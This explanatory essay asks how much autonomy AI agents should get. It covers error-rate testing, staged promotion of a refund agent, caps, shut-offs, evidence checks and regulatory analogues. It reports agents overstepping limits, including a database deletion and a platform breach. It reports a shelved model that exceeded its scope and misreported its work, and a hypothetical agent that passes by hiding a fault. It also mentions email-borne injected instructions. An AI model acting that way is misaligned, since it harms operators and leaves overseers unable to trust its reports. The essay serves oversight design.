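Suppose an agent's true error rate is 1%. It gets each trial right with probability 0.99, and it gets n independent trials all right with probability 0.99^n. At 299 trials, this falls just below 5%. An agent that bad would therefore pass a 299-trial test without an error less than one time in 20, and a worse agent would pass even less often. This is what it means to claim an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For any other error rate r, the number of clean trials is

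n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r

A test that allows no errors also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still fail a 299-trial test about 26% of the time. The shop can reduce this problem by running 773 trials and allowing up to three errors. Passing this longer test supports the same claim, and the better agent would pass it 99% of the time.

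The calculation fails if the shop keeps testing new versions until one passes. If ten versions all have a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one completes 299 trials without an error is about 40%. The calculation also fails if the trials are too alike, since 299 copies of one claim amount to a single trial. It covers only the kinds of claim in the test, so a new type of fraud would require a new test.

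### A refund agent moves up and down

Most of the pass marks come from the shop's earlier figures. Paying after review is worthwhile if fewer than about 2.9% of the agent's refunds are wrong, and paying without review is better still if fewer than about 0.5% are. The shop applies the marks to one type of claim at a time, such as damaged goods.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
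|---|---|---|
| Silent | Records a decision that no clerk sees | None |
| Recommending | Shows its decision to the clerk handling the claim | Under 10% wrong: 29 clean decisions |
| Acting with approval | Prepares the payment and waits for a clerk | Under 2.9% wrong: 103 clean decisions; clerks catch 14 planted errors out of 14 |
| Acting alone | Pays at once | Under 0.5% wrong: 592 clean decisions |

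The 10% mark is a matter of choice, because a bad recommendation mostly wastes a clerk's time. The planted errors matter more, because the case for acting with approval assumes that clerks catch 80% of mistakes, and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that people can fall far below that. Catching 14 out of 14 planted errors supports a rate above 80% with 95% confidence. If a clerk misses one, the shop needs 21 catches out of 22 to support the same conclusion.

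At 100 claims a day, the agent could collect 592 decisions in about a week. The shop should still wait before letting it act alone, because some frauds are discovered only when a bank or another customer complains. For a type of claim that arrives once a week, collecting 592 decisions would take more than 11 years, so in practice the agent would never qualify to handle that type alone.

The shop also needs a rule for reversing a promotion. Suppose it audits 20 of the agent's 100 daily refunds, and sends the agent back to the approval stage if a batch of 100 audited refunds contains two or more errors. An agent that is wrong 0.3% of the time would fail about 4% of batches, or roughly three a year, which is a tolerable nuisance. If a new fraud raised the error rate to 5%, the agent would fail 96% of batches.

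However, each batch takes five days to fill, and in that time the agent would pay about 25 wrong refunds at a loss of $495 each. Demoting the agent would not recover the money, so the shop also needs limits that work before anyone has counted the errors.

### Limiting what a mistake can cost

Limits on the effects of an agent's actions can work even when all its judgments are wrong, as long as the agent can't change those limits. For example, a narrow credential might let a refund agent return money to the card used for the purchase but not add a new payee. The agent could still refund someone who isn't entitled to it, but hidden text in an email couldn't get it to send the money to a stranger's account.

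A spending cap has to cover the total as well as each payment, because a limit of $500 per refund still allows 1,000 wrong refunds. The software also has to enforce the cap, which Knight Capital's software did not do. Even an enforced cap applies only to the transactions it covers. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, the agents' $300 budgets did not restrict the bills they sent to strangers.

Delaying an irreversible action can make it easy to undo. Suppose the shop holds each refund for a day, and routine checks during that day stop nine out of ten wrong ones. The average loss from a wrong refund falls from $495 to about $50. The agent then needs to be right only about 91% of the time to act without a clerk, instead of 99%, and the number of clean trials needed to show this falls from 299 to 32. However, honest customers wait a day longer for their money, and the delay prevents no losses if nobody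 checks the refunds during that day.

An automatic shut-off limits harm that builds up over time. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research jobs, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Knight's trading had been stopped after 35 seconds, its unwanted positions would have reached about $86 million instead of $6.65 billion, assuming they grew at their average rate. A 35-second stop would have been too late for PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds.

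The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agent took over several days during its breach of the platform. A fast switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the breach. Noticing requires monitoring, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

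### Proof of the facts before each action

Caps and credentials don't show whether a particular refund is due. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that before any high-risk action, an agent should have to prove the relevant facts with evidence it can't produce itself. The idea comes from professions such as medicine, where a pharmacist doesn't examine a doctor's reasoning, but the doctor can't prescribe a controlled drug without a valid licence.

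For the refund agent, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The agent declares the refund it wants to pay. A separate program, the hub, gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each independent source. The order system confirms the purchase and price, the warehouse confirms that the goods came back, and the card processor confirms that the money will return to the original card.
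3. The hub checks that every signature is genuine, that each statement carries the right identifier and has not expired, and that none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule, and refuses the payment unless the rule allows it.
4. If the rule allows the payment, the hub makes it, or gives the agent a token that works for that payment only. It records the decision in a log that would reveal any later tampering.

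The identifier stops the agent from using one customer's evidence for another customer's refund. In Salfeld-Nebgen's own example, an agent can release new software only after three services confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that at least two reviewers approved it with no comments left open, and that a security scan found no serious flaws.

These checks address wrong beliefs directly. At PocketOS, a rule could have required the hosting company to confirm that no live service was using the volume, so the agent's guess about the test environment would have made no difference. This would have worked only if PocketOS had listed deletions as governed actions in advance and the token the agent found had been useless without the hub's permission.

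If 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong and the checks stop three-quarters of those, about 0.5% of the refunds it pays will be wrong. That turns an average loss of $5 per refund into a gain of about $2.50. This assumes that the checks cost nothing and never block a valid claim. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that collecting several statements adds delay and engineering work, and may not suit routine actions.

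Some errors would still get through. A source can sign a false statement, and a fact can change between the check and the payment. An agent could also do harm through a series of steps that are each allowed. So far there is only a working prototype, and Salfeld-Nebgen gives no measurements of how many bad actions it would stop.

DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reaches a similar conclusion by asking who judges whether an agent has succeeded. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the diagnostic that revealed the fault. If success is judged only by whether the job finishes, the agent can pass by hiding the problem. He therefore argues that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. Likewise, the refund agent's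 promotions should depend on bank records, not on the agent's own account of its work.

### Rules for machines, medicine and markets

Industrial safety rules start from the accident and work back to the reliability needed to prevent it. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for equipment that prevents accidents, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high. For equipment that rarely has to act, each level sets a range for the average chance that it fails when needed:

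| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials to show it is below the upper end |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If dangerous pressure occurs once a year and the operator will accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the valve can fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which puts it in SIL 3. The trial counts come from the formula above, not from the standard. Nobody could stage 30,000 emergencies, so engineers rely heavily on backup equipment, strict design rules and failure data for components. Comparable failure data for a language model would be hard to collect, because its mistakes depend on what people ask it.

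The level applies to the valve, which is separate from the software that runs the tank. A mediocre controller can be acceptable if a very reliable valve backs it up. For an AI agent, this suggests spending the most effort on proving that the cap or shut-off works, since it is far simpler than the agent.

Medical regulators pay more attention to how closely a prediction leads to treatment. A 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, sorts software into four categories, with IV carrying the greatest potential impact:

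| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it adds to what a doctor already knows, and it drives care if it guides the next test or treatment. In the last column, someone acts on the output immediately. A program that detects strokes could therefore move from category II to category IV with no change to its predictions. The framework assigns the category before considering how accurate the software is, and a higher category calls for stronger evidence. The framework's weakness is that a label can be out of date. If busy doctors follow every suggestion, a program officially classified as informing care is driving it in practice.

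US trading rules limit the damage a trading program can do, however good its record. Under the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or apparent duplication. The broker, not its customer, must control these checks and run them before an order reaches the market. The broker's chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's loss came after the rule took effect and led to the SEC's first case under it, so the rule did not guarantee that a broker had connected its limits properly.

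### Payments that depend on a fraud record

The closest legal match to the shop's scheme is in the EU's 2018 technical standards for payment authentication. People who pay online normally have to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. A payment company may skip this for payments that it judges to be low-risk, but only up to an amount that depends on its own measured fraud rate. For cards, the limits are:

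| Largest payment without the extra check | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

A company that is allowed to skip the check on payments of a certain size has to measure its fraud rate every quarter. If the rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, the company loses the exemption for that size of payment until it has spent a quarter back within the limit. The scheme sensibly considers both a company's record and the consequences of an error, since a company has to show a much lower fraud rate before it can skip the check on larger payments. But because the exemption ends only after two quarters above the limit, a company whose fraud rate jumps in January can keep it until the summer.

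The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google launched in September 2025, records what the customer agreed to. A customer who is present uses a cryptographic key to sign the exact basket and price. One who will be away signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent shops within them. If the grocery service had required a signed basket, Operator could not have bought Geoffrey Fowler's $31 eggs without his signature. However, a signature doesn't show that a purchase is good, and a customer who signs loose limits leaves most of the decision to the agent.

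### What AI laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight. They apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public services. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Stopping a system must leave it in a safe state, which matters for an agent that could be halfway through a job.

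Two competent people must separately confirm a match from some remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. If each person would independently miss a fifth of the wrong matches, 4% would get past both.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment does not postpone duties already in force, such as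 the bans on certain uses of AI.

The high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so Article 14 would probably apply to a European version of Michigan's fraud system but not to the shop's refund agent.

Article 14 sets no minimum for the number of errors overseers must catch. A company could supply a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The evidence on human approval suggests that many arrangements that don't work would pass a checklist. Planting a few errors for reviewers to catch, as the shop does, would be a modest version of the experiment.

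Singapore has written guidance specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the current version, dated May and updated in June. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to choose the points at which a person must approve an action. Because the framework is voluntary, its effect depends on whether companies follow it.

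Security agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, announced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). They advise organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish. TechInformed lists the five areas of risk in the guidance: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The advice applies only until evaluation methods and standards mature, so the agencies leave room to give measured reliability more weight later.

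### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. In IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the model would go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

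People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on the tests of authorised scope and of reporting its actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). A company therefore can't assume that a good record with one model carries over to the next. When the shop's supplier changes the model, the agent should go back to running silently, which would cause a delay of perhaps a week.

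The reporting failure also threatens other safeguards. A person who reviews an agent's work usually starts from its summary, and an operator can't demote an agent for errors its summary leaves out.

OpenAI also bases what it allows on the harm a model could do. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence from August 2026 that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to IANS, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development while it tested more safeguards, then released the model in September with stronger controls.

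OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose capability had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and held back a later model because of its conduct. These decisions are consistent if the safeguards around Astra are good enough. But Jain's statement didn't include the later model's scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to passing. OpenAI also set the test, marked it and decided what to do, although it had a commercial reason to release the later model.

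OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes stages for the models themselves, from sealed research environments to closely monitored use inside the company, and then to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability may bring behaviour nobody has seen before.

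### Which practices have been tested

Researchers have tested reviewers more than any of the other practices, including in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocks forbidden tool calls, and it reduced leaks of personal data.

There is less evidence for staged permission. Google's cooling system moved up a stage without any reported disaster, but nobody ran a similar system without the stages for comparison. The tiers that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks are still a working draft. Rabanser and colleagues recommend raising reliability requirements as autonomy increases, but they did not test this.

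Caps and shut-offs are much easier to test than an agent's judgement. The shop can try to send a $501 refund and see within a minute whether the software refuses it. On a quiet afternoon, it can order the agent to stop and time how long that takes. These tests don't show whether the limit is set at the right level, but either one would have revealed a fault like Knight's unconnected limit.

### Measured reliability or worst-case consequence

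People who want permission to depend on measured reliability can point out that almost every useful action has a terrible worst case. Automatic braking occasionally causes a crash, but a rule that considered only the worst crash would have kept it out of cars and led to many more collisions. Judgements about consequences are also less reliable than they seem, as Sufi's ratings of software tools showed.

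Tests can't reveal a disaster that is rare enough, or one that an attacker designs after testing ends, which is the case for basing permission on the harm a system could do. DeBardeleben argues that trust should depend on what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. He cites Anthropic, which reported low levels of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 but still restricted access to it because of the damage its hacking ability could do.

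DeBardeleben also argues that an AI system, unlike an employee, has no career or reputation to lose. This matters more for shortcuts that an employee would avoid for fear of the consequences than for honest mistakes, which people make even when they could be fired. It matters especially if the shortcuts are too rare to appear in a test.

For many ordinary decisions, the two approaches give the same answer. Acting alone pays only if the error rate is below B/(B + L), where B is the gain from a right action and L is the loss from a wrong one. Putting that rate into the formula for clean trials gives

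n ≈ 3 × (1 + L/B)

The larger the possible loss, the longer the record of reliable performance an agent needs before it is allowed to act. The refund agent needs about 300 error-free trials, or a little over 30 if the shop holds each payment for a day, while the agent on the electricity grid needs about 300 million.

The approaches conflict when an operator could never collect that many trials, or when the loss has no known limit. More testing won't settle such cases, and a good record on small decisions is weak evidence about large ones. It is better to cap the loss first, then use the agent's record to set how much freedom it gets under the cap. Where no cap is possible, as with sending out customers' private files, a person or an independent check of the facts should stay in place however good the record is. At the shop, a year of clean audits might justify raising the agent's daily total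 from $10,000 to $50,000, but it shouldn't be grounds for letting the agent add a new payee.
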